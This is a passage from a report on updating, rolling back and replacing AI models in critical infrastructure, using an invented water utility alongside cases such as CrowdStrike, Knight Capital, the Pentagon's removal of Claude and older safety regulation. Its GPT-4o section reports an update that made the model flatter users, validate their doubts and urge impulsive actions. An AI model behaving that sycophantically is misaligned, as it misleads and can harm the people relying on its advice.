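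The earlier releases had all succeeded, which made the process seem safe, but none of them had exercised the faulty part. Several smooth updates to model B in fair weather could be misleading in the same way.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Linux and macOS computers didn't use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

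CrowdStrike withdrew the file within about an hour and a half, but this did little for machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early as Windows starts, so many crashed again before they could receive a correction. An analyst quoted in TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike* said that administrators had to attach a keyboard to each machine, start it in safe mode, delete the file and restart. Some couldn't get the keys to their encrypted drives. Microsoft's *KB5042429* offered a tool that automated some of the steps, but someone still had to start each physical machine from a USB stick or similar device. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

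CrowdStrike had released the file without a staged rollout. If it had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The company now tries such updates on a small group first, which is called a canary test, then releases them to successively larger groups with a waiting period between each. Customers can now choose when and where these updates arrive. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs, made the software check for missing ones, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

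Staging updates to security software makes customers in the last group wait longer for protection against a new attack. An operator may face the same tradeoff between speed and testing if a supplier finds a dangerous fault in a model. The operator can shorten the stages in an emergency but shouldn't skip the first one, since even an hour on one machine would have exposed CrowdStrike's mistake.

### When the supplier retires a hosted model

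The utility can keep an old copy of model B on its own server for as long as the hardware lasts. It can't keep a copy of model C, but it can ask for a dated version by name, which should stop the supplier from silently substituting a newer one until the supplier retires that version.

OpenAI promises different periods of notice before retiring different kinds of model, and can shorten them over safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets one minimum notice period for all the company's publicly released models. Companies that host other developers' models may have their own rules, as DigitalOcean does.

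| Supplier | Type of model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image generation | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | Hosted models | 14 days, though it may adjust this for commercial models from other companies |

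In practice the notice can be shorter than an operator expects. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although the minimum for generally available models is six, and the announcement doesn't give a reason. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told users of Claude Opus 4.5 that it would retire the model on 22 January, 60 days later. It had retired Claude Opus 4.1 that August, a year after releasing it. A utility that expects a pump to last twenty years may have to replace its language model almost every year.

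Suppose that the utility needs two weeks to replay old alarms through a new version of model C, four weeks to run it in shadow and six weeks to release it in stages. That takes 84 days, so with 60 days' notice the old version would be retired 24 days before the work was finished. The utility should start testing a successor when the supplier releases it, without waiting for the retirement notice. If the replacement still isn't ready when the old version is retired, staff should go back to sorting alarms unaided, which they will have practised.

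Other changes can also break a system. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its programming interface that returns an error instead of an answer when software sends "temperature", a setting that many developers use to make answers less random. Anthropic also warns that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they offer, and that customers on any cloud platform shouldn't rely on an email to learn the date. Testing tools can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation service, so the utility should keep its test cases and results on its own computers.

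### Approving future updates in advance

Regulators have a related problem in deciding which updates need fresh approval. If the maker of a medical device needs approval for every significant update, it may leave a flawed model in place to avoid the paperwork. But if it can change the model freely, the product soon differs from the one the regulator approved.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for:

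- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The plan can cover both manual and automatic changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data its developers hadn't used in training. They also compared the two versions within groups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse. That check would catch flips concentrated in one of the groups, but it could miss flips scattered across them or concentrated in a group that nobody thought to define.

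If a rule allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lose five points without breaking it, so it makes sense to compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

The FDA wants the plans to cover a limited number of specific changes, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*. An authorised plan doesn't give blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself, take on a new medical use or be replaced by an entirely different model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The timing is awkward for a retrofit because the FDA authorises the plan along with the device. The maker of a device already in hospitals without a plan would normally have to apply again to add one.

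Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, probably because it counted a narrower set of devices. The study Eglovitch describes found that both new and experienced manufacturers had obtained plans, but it couldn't identify what was stopping the rest. Some may find it hard to predict, before a device is on sale, which changes it will need.

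Other governments are moving in the same direction. The EU's AI Act exempts changes that a provider defined in advance from a new conformity assessment, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. British law doesn't yet provide for such plans, but the medicines regulator supports them, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA AI Airlock* describes simulations in which monitoring detected a decline, triggered an update that the regulator had already agreed to, and checked whether the update had worked.

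The invented utility could borrow the idea when it renews its contract for model B, letting the supplier retrain the model on new river data as long as the retrained version passes an agreed replay test and causes no unacceptable flips in storms. Any other change, such as a new input or a higher maximum dose, would need the treatment manager's approval first.

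## Rolling back, replacing and removing a model

Some updates will go wrong even after passing every agreed test. The hypothetical water utility has kept the old version of model B ready to run so that it can roll back, or return the system to that earlier version, if this happens. A rollback would require more than the old model file, however. Sometimes there is no earlier version to go back to, and the utility has to replace the model or do without it.

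### What a rollback has to restore

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Engineers can put the old file of weights back and check its hash to confirm that it's the right one. The model's behaviour also depends on other things that may have changed in the same update:

| What to restore | What could go wrong at the utility otherwise |
|---|---|
| Weights | The server loads the wrong version |
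| Prompts | Model C, which advises on alarms, follows instructions that staff wrote for its successor |
| Settings | Model B, which sets the chlorine dose, keeps a maximum dose meant for the new version |
| Data formats | Model A's demand forecast arrives in units that model B no longer expects |
| Linked models | Model B corrects for errors in the new model A that the old one doesn't make |
| Staff procedures | Operators watch for the new version's mistakes and miss the old version's |

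Data formats are easy to overlook in a rollback. Suppose the new model A gives its forecast in cubic metres an hour, where the old one used litres a second, and the engineers adjusted model B to match. If they then roll back only model A, it might forecast 100 litres a second, which is 360 cubic metres an hour, and model B would read this as 100 cubic metres an hour. If model B relied on that figure alone, it would add less than a third of the chlorine needed. The water would leave the plant with about 0.4 mg/L of chlorine instead of 1.5, even though both models were working as designed.

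The utility should therefore save each working combination of models, prompts, settings and procedures under one label, and restore it as a whole. It should also tell the operators which version is running, preferably on the control screen.

### What it can't restore

A rollback can't undo what the model has already done. Suppose the utility needs 160 minutes to notice a faulty version of model B, decide to reverse it and restore the old one. By then model B has set 32 doses, and the first badly treated water reached customers 40 minutes earlier. A rollback is too slow to protect them, so the simple controller has to take over within minutes. Engineers can then restore the old version without rushing. The utility also needs a log of everything the faulty version did, so that staff know which water to test and which customers to warn.

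Rolling back a model doesn't return the plant to its earlier condition. If a bad pumping schedule has nearly emptied the tanks, the old model may restart in a situation that its training data never covered. Staff may have to refill the tanks by hand before putting the old model back in control.

The old version also still has whatever faults led the utility to replace it. If ammonia in the river had made model B's doses too low, rolling back to model B could make them too low again. An old version might also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. The utility should record how long it's willing to run each saved version and under what limits.

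Finally, the old version may no longer be available. If the supplier of a hosted model has retired it, the customer cannot roll back to it, even with every prompt and setting saved.

### Whether there is enough time

Suppose that a faulty update to model A leaves the pumps off, and that the full tanks hold enough water for six hours of average demand. Staff take 40 minutes to detect the problem, 30 to decide what to do and 90 to restore the old version. That is two hours and 40 minutes in total, so they finish with three hours and 20 minutes to spare. The margin is much smaller if the tanks aren't full:

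| Situation | Water lasts | Old version back after | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tanks, average demand | 6 hours | 2 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Half-full tanks, average demand | 3 hours | 2 h 40 min | 20 min |
| Half-full tanks, demand 50% higher | 2 hours | 2 h 40 min | None; 40 min too late |
| Full tanks, but the supplier has retired the old version | 6 hours | About 3 weeks | None |

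In the third situation, letting the operator on duty apply a written stop rule might cut the decision from 30 minutes to five, but the rollback would still finish 15 minutes too late. If the utility also kept the old version loaded on a second server, so that restoring it took 20 minutes, the whole process would take 65 minutes, with almost an hour to spare.

Such improvements don't help with a retired version. Three weeks is 84 times as long as the stored water lasts, so the utility would have to run the pumps another way. Setting them by hand takes 15 minutes an hour, or 126 hours over the three weeks. One operator per shift could manage that if models B and C kept working. Even with a backup file, the utility would depend on its staff's ability to run the pumps.

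### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software release, and one of its attempts to reverse the release made the problem worse. The software was a conventional program for sending orders to the stock market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, describes the failure, though Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

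The program took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled the original. It once had a feature called Power Peg, which used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed code for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag now started the new feature on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

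Knight had followed the normally good practice of installing the code in stages over several days, but the earlier stages presumably never tested the flag with real orders because the exchange's programme began only on 1 August. When the market opened that morning, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

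Knight's staff searched for the fault while the program stayed connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. If Knight divided its orders evenly among the servers, the share of flagged orders that triggered the fault rose from one in eight to all.

The old code was harmless only while no order carried the flag. Knight restored it while orders still carried the flag, which is the same mistake as restoring model A without model B. Trying the rollback on one server with a few test orders would probably have revealed the problem.

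The bigger mistake was to keep trading during the search. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that could have stopped the orders. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The company later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013).

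A water utility can't simply disconnect its chlorine pump, as Knight could have disconnected from the market. The equivalent step is to switch to the simple controller or hand dosing before looking for the cause.

### OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out a much cleaner rollback in April 2025, withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

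The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings probably amplified the shift.

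OpenAI's tests missed this because none of the checks required before release measured sycophancy. The automated tests had good results, and a trial with a small number of users had mostly positive ones. But the trial was badly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called that the wrong decision. The invented utility could similarly let an experienced operator's doubts delay an update to model B, even when the replay results are excellent.

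OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the old version was back about five days after the first users lost it.

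OpenAI could move this fast because it hosted the model and still had the earlier version. Users didn't have to install anything, whereas after CrowdStrike's faulty update, people had to fix many of the crashed machines one by one. Central hosting also spread the fault widely. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they had to wait for OpenAI to act. The rollback also couldn't reverse any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

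Even this reversal would have been too slow for some infrastructure, since the final step alone took four times as long as the hypothetical utility's water would last. An operator using a hosted model should plan to rely on its own fallback for the first day, even if the supplier is good at rollbacks.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026, the US Department of Defense decided to remove Anthropic's models altogether. Anthropic had become the first AI company cleared for the department's classified networks in late 2024. When the removal began, its model Claude was the only language model publicly known to have been in use there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude summarised and analysed information but couldn't operate weapons. The places where staff used it included the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by the contractor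 Palantir.

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had disagreed over how the department could use the model. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting uses associated with the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". The department also argued that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

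In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, and the department formally notified the company in March. Anthropic called the designation unlawful and sued. On 27 August a federal judge in California blocked the blacklisting but left the department free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

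The department gave itself six months to remove Claude. According to McNamee, who cites The Washington Post, the military kept using it in Maven in the meantime, including for operations in Iran, because no replacement was ready. In early June, more than three months after the designation, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. The department announced in early October, just over a month after its target, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

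A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there took months. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report, likewise attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

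Kahn also worried about the people using the replacement. Staff who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. They might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The same can happen to operators after an update.

Accounts conflict over when Claude left Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said the military was still actively using Claude in late September, according to a Russian-language summary, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). The summary says Claude had been deeply embedded in Maven but doesn't specify whether the September use was there or elsewhere.

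Both accounts could be true if that use was in the 10% of work that hadn't moved. They may also use different definitions of "moved", since a new model may become the default while the old one stays available. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview on 11 October that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact. The interview took place after the announced end of use, so his statement doesn't establish what happened in September. Palantir and the department also have an interest in describing the change as smooth, and neither appears to have published usage logs.

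Michael conceded without reservation that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He now wants several models. He also told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

### Keeping an alternative ready

The Pentagon's experience is a good argument for having an alternative before a dispute or failure makes one necessary. The department spent months on testing and approval after it decided to switch, so an untested alternative is of little use.

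A utility can prepare to replace a model without keeping a second supplier running all the time. Suppose the supplier of model C withdraws it without notice once every ten years. The invented utility needs 84 days to bring in an unfamiliar replacement, and an extra operator to sort alarms in the meantime costs $2,400 a day, or about $202,000 in all. If the utility chose a likely replacement now and tested it on old alarms twice a year, the gap would shrink to 28 days. A second supplier in constant use would remove the gap, but the subscription, testing and training would cost $60,000 a year.

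| Average cost per year | Preparation | Covering the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 0 | $20,200 | $20,200 |
| Tested alternative, not in use | $10,000 | $6,700 | $16,700 |
| Second supplier in constant use | $60,000 | About 0 | $60,000 |

The tested alternative costs slightly less than having no alternative, but it would cost more if withdrawals happened less than about once every 13 years. Keeping a second supplier in constant use would cost less than the tested alternative only if sudden withdrawals happened at least once every 16 months or so.

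These figures assume that staff can sort alarms safely without AI. If they can't, even a 28-day gap could be dangerous, and the case for a second supplier becomes much stronger. The case is also stronger for an operator with many plants, which can spread the cost of testing across them. A working alternative also gives the operator some bargaining power when a supplier raises its price or changes its terms.

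The added complexity is a drawback even when money isn't a problem. Two models need two sets of prompts, two accounts to secure and two series of updates to check for negative flips. Operators have to learn both models' weaknesses, and may mix them up in an emergency. Two suppliers can also fail together if they share a cloud region. For model B, a second company's dosing software would have to be trained on the same river and pass the same tests, so the simple controller and hand dosing are better first alternatives.

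### Terms for leaving

An operator can make a future exit easier through its contract. For model C, the utility should ask for:

- enough notice before the supplier retires the model, ends the service or changes what customers may use it for;
- continued service on the old terms during that period, even if the two sides are in dispute;
- copies of its prompts, settings, logs and test results in a format that other software can read;
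- help with the move, at a price agreed in advance;
- deletion of the utility's data afterwards, confirmed in writing.

The utility needs 84 days to bring in a replacement, so the notice period should be calculated from that figure. The Pentagon overran its six months by about a fifth, and the same overrun would extend the utility's plan to roughly 100 days. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests asking suppliers for about 120 days' notice. Some suppliers publish a minimum of 60 days or less.

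Both sides should also settle the permitted uses before staff come to depend on the model. When the Pentagon and Anthropic reached an impasse over permitted uses, the military was already using Claude in operations.

A small utility may not get all of this, especially mid-contract. It can still export its prompts and logs every month without the supplier's help. If the supplier refuses to promise more notice, the utility should record the refusal and plan to run without model C once the existing notice period ends.

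### Rehearsing the switch and confirming removal

The utility's 90-minute allowance for restoring model A is a guess until somebody has done it. Engineers should first restore the saved set on a spare server, replay a day of old readings and check that the results match those on record. They can then repeat the rollback on the live system at a quiet hour, with staff ready to set the pumps by hand. Whoever does it should work from the written instructions, and preferably shouldn't have written them. A rehearsal is also a good time to try a partial failure, such as one server keeping the new version.

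Removing a model for good takes more than switching it off. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers for nine years, and that unused code caused the loss. The utility should follow the dependency map forward from the model and confirm that every person and system that used its output has another source. It can then revoke the model's passwords and permissions, block its network connections, and delete its software and any scheduled tasks that call it. One offline copy is worth keeping as evidence for investigations.

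Each blocked request is a sign that something still depends on the model, so staff should watch the blocked connections long enough to catch rare uses. A weekly report will show up within days, but a tool that someone opens only during floods might not appear for a year. The utility should also ask its contractors to check their systems, since a model can remain in use through a contractor's software after the utility has closed its account.

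The utility should record separately when a replacement took over, when the old model received its last request and when staff removed its access. Those dates and the logs behind them would make a dispute like the one over Maven easy to settle. An inspector can ask for these records and the timings from the latest rehearsal, then have staff try to reach the removed model with its old account.

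## How safety was imposed late on earlier technologies

Operators can do everything described so far voluntarily, but many won't, because the work is expensive and the service seems to be running well. Lawmakers and regulators met the same reluctance with older technologies that had spread before anyone settled how to make them safe. This section compares train braking, medical devices, coal-fired power plants, airliner fuel tanks, and computers that couldn't handle the year 2000.

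Each time, somebody had to decide what to do about the equipment already in use. One option is grandfathering, which exempts that equipment from a new rule, temporarily or indefinitely. Grandfathering is appealing because the owners bought the equipment lawfully and would object to paying for it twice. But the exempt equipment is also the oldest, and often the least safe.

### Automatic brakes for American trains

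Positive train control (PTC) stops a train when its driver makes a dangerous mistake. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), it continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed, its weight and the slope of the track. It warns the driver of a likely violation, such as passing a red signal, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. Nobody can release them until the train has stopped. Railways keep their existing signals and dispatchers and add PTC to them, much as the invented water utility would add a monitor and a simple controller to model B, which sets the chlorine dose.

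In 1922 American regulators ordered 49 railroads to install early forms of automatic train control on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. In 1970, after a collision in Darien, Connecticut, the National Transportation Safety Board first recommended that the rail regulator study wider use. The board investigates accidents but can't make rules. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, warned in 1998 that the cost of PTC might force cuts in passenger services and push travellers onto less safe forms of transport. In 2004 it told Congress that PTC would cost more than its direct safety benefits were worth.

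On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver missed the signal while texting. Partly because chlorine gas from a 2005 collision had killed nine people, Congress was already considering a requirement for positive train control (PTC), which can automatically brake a train to prevent a collision. The bill became law 34 days after Chatsworth. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to fit PTC on main lines that carried passengers and on busy freight lines that carried the most toxic cargo, with no general exemption for existing track and locomotives. Railroads could avoid the requirement on some lines by rerouting the toxic cargo, which helped reduce the total mileage that needed PTC from about 70,000 to 60,000.

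Most railroads were unlikely to meet that date. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), an audit for Congress, found that PTC needed more than 20 major components, many of them still in development. By the end of 2012, railroads had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. Commuter lines generally had to wait for the freight companies whose tracks they used. FRA officials feared that a rushed system would break down.

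As the deadline approached, many railroads considered halting passenger trains, or shipments of essential supplies for farming and water purification, according to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing. Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment. Fatal accidents in December 2017 and February 2018 happened on lines where railroads had started installing PTC but it wasn't yet working. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

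The railroads paid most of the cost. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2018) cited costs of $10.6 billion for freight companies and $3.5 billion for passenger lines. The federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, and state and local governments were likely to pay most of the commuter railroads' share.

The FRA estimated that PTC would cost $13.2 billion in total and produce $674 million in safety benefits, or about five cents for every dollar spent. GAO had little confidence in the precise figures, partly because some of the data were up to ten years old, but it agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits. The FRA couldn't act on that result, because Congress had already required the system and left the agency little discretion to choose something cheaper. PTC would almost certainly have failed the ordinary cost test in the nuclear backfit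 rule.

Supporters of positive train control (PTC) could point to 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that the NTSB had investigated and considered preventable with the system (NTSB, 2021). The board estimated that PTC could have saved 303 lives, or about six a year, and prevented 6,800 injuries over 50 years (CNN, 2019). But trespassers and people at road crossings, whom PTC isn't designed to protect, made up 95% of the 7,695 rail-related deaths in the decade to February 2016.

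The figure of 154 accidents is a judgement made in hindsight by an agency that had campaigned for PTC for decades. There is less evidence of what PTC has done since 2020. The Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents. The institute also reports that the overall accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but little of that can be due to PTC, which the Congressional Research Service expected to prevent less than 2% of collisions and derailments. The railroads' quarterly returns may provide better evidence. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), railroads must count the times PTC intervened and probably prevented an accident, as well as the times it failed.

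PTC still leaves gaps. FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next* lists low-speed collisions and collisions at the ends of station tracks among the problems the NTSB wants solved. The NTSB also found that a lack of PTC protection contributed to a March 2024 collision in which one Norfolk Southern train ran into the back of another (Stephens, 2025, *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research*).

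Trains have also come to depend on the safeguard. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that problems outside the locomotive stopped PTC from starting on about 1,130 trains in 2023, and that there were eight wider outages. A train generally can't set off if its PTC fails to start, which can strand passengers and freight. In October 2024, almost four years after the rollout was completed, the FRA proposed a permanent fallback for wide outages that would let trains run under speed limits for 24 hours, then only much more slowly.

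### Medical devices that stayed on the market

Before 1976, American law did not generally require manufacturers to show that a medical device was safe before selling it. A government committee appointed in 1969 estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries over ten years, 731 of them fatal, according to *The FDA*, a book chapter. Most of the problems involved heart valves, pacemakers and contraceptive devices placed in the womb. One of those contraceptives, the Dalkon Shield, added to the pressure for a law, according to a history by the FDA. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976.

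The law divided devices into three classes by risk. A manufacturer of a class III device, the riskiest, normally needed premarket approval, which usually means submitting clinical data to show that the device is safe and effective. But class III types already on sale before 28 May 1976 could stay on the market without this approval. A company could also sell a new device of the same type through an easier route, known as 510(k), by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

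This was supposed to be temporary. The FDA would review each of the old class III types and either demand full evidence or move it to a lower class. More than 170 types were waiting when the programme began in the late 1970s, according to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*. In 1990 Congress told the agency to re-examine those that remained and set a schedule. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that the review was still not finished. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA had cleared 228 class III submissions through the easier route, and these were more likely than submissions for lower-risk devices to involve implants or life-sustaining equipment.

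In 2009, 26 types of medical device still needed a decision from the FDA. The agency aimed to finish by mid-2015 but did not do so until December 2019, according to GAO, 43 years after the temporary arrangement began.

According to the list in the FDA's *515 Project Status*, ten of those last 26 types stayed in class III and needed full approval, ten moved to a lower class, and six were split between classes by use or technology. Demanding clinical evidence for everything in 1976 would therefore have wasted effort on some devices that didn't need it. But the ten that stayed in class III included automated defibrillators, which waited until 2015 for a decision, and two kinds of metal-on-metal hip, which waited until 2016. The FDA could have sorted the types roughly by risk in the first few years and dealt with the riskiest then.

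Comparison with older products also let small design changes add up, so a new device might differ little from the last one but a lot from the first. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 back to the products their makers had compared them with, then to the products those had been compared with. It found 771 such links among 477 meshes. The older devices can change too. The FDA has acknowledged that changes made to a pre-1976 device over four decades could together require a review.

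Manufacturers paid for the new evidence, while patients bore the risk from devices that were not yet required to have it. The effect of the 1976 law is hard to measure. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. The easier route accounted for 99% of all the devices and about 97% of those recalled. After allowing for time on the market, devices with full approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as the others.

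Recall counts don't show that full approval makes devices worse, because they can't separate the effect of the review from the danger of the device. Full approval applies to the riskiest products, which also get more monitoring after they go on sale, so their faults are more likely to come to light. A regulator comparing old AI with newly approved AI would have the same problem.

### Coal plants and the exemption that lasted

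The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal emission limits for new power plants, and for old ones whose owners modified them. Congress passed the law because air pollution had become a national political issue, not in response to any single accident. Other existing plants were exempt from the new limits, though states could still regulate them to meet air-quality targets. The exemption seemed reasonable at the time because designing pollution controls into a new plant usually costs less than adding them to an old one, and lawmakers expected the old plants to wear out.

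A strict rule that applies only to new equipment makes old equipment more valuable. Suppose the invented water utility could rebuild model B for $2.5 million and save $0.5 million a year in chemicals and upkeep. The rebuild would pay for itself in five years. If a new law required $1 million of safety evidence for any new model but exempted existing ones, the rebuild would take seven years to pay for itself, and the utility might keep the old model. If the law required the same evidence for both, the utility would spend the $1 million either way, and the rebuild would again pay for itself in five years.

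Owners could also keep an old plant going by replacing its parts. Under the New Source Review programme, created in 1977, an existing plant has to meet modern standards if its owner makes a major modification that significantly increases emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count. Replacing a leaking tube is clearly routine, but an owner who replaces most of a boiler over ten years may end up with something close to a new one. In 1999 the federal government sued seven power companies, alleging that they had carried out major modifications and called them maintenance. Lawyers were still arguing years later about what counted as routine.

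The economist Robert Stavins argues in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) that treating old and new plants differently slows the replacement of old ones, makes pollution control more expensive in the long run, and under some conditions can lead to more pollution than having no rule. Garth Heutel's *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (2011) examines the owner's decision to keep or replace an old unit. The exemption gives the owner a reason to wait.

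The measured effects are smaller than the theory allows. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), a study of American power companies by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, found that regulation had slowed the replacement of old capacity but that this ageing had no statistically significant effect on total emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, examined the duty triggered by modifying a plant. Plants at greater risk of enforcement spent less on capital improvements, but the study found no discernible effect on emissions or on the plants' other inputs.

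There is fairly good evidence that the exemption kept old plants running longer and that the modification rule discouraged investment in them. The evidence that the exemption made the air dirtier overall is weak. Other factors, such as fuel prices and electricity demand, also affect when a plant closes, and their effects are hard to separate from the exemption's.

Congress largely avoided the problem for sulphur dioxide in 1990 by limiting the total that power plants could emit, whatever their age. The limit applied to the largest and dirtiest plants from 1995 and to most others from 2000. Owners could trade allowances, so an old plant could stay open if its owner cut its emissions or paid someone else to cut theirs. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 36% from 1990 to 2004, even though they generated more electricity from coal. Part of the fall happened because low-sulphur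 coal had become cheaper to transport. Plant owners and their customers paid for the controls, whereas people who lived downwind had borne much of the harm from the exemption during the 25 years before the limit began.

### Fuel tanks after TWA 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island soon after take-off, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited. The most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank, though investigators couldn't be certain. Until then, designers had relied on keeping sparks out of fuel tanks and accepted that the vapour inside would sometimes be flammable.

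As a first step, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required manufacturers in 2001 to review their fuel tank designs for possible sources of ignition. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also wanted inerting, a second layer of protection that replaces some of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen so that the fuel vapour can't burn. Advisory groups that included airlines and manufacturers had judged this too expensive. FAA engineers then developed a simpler system that separates nitrogen from air the aircraft already supplies, which removed much of the objection.

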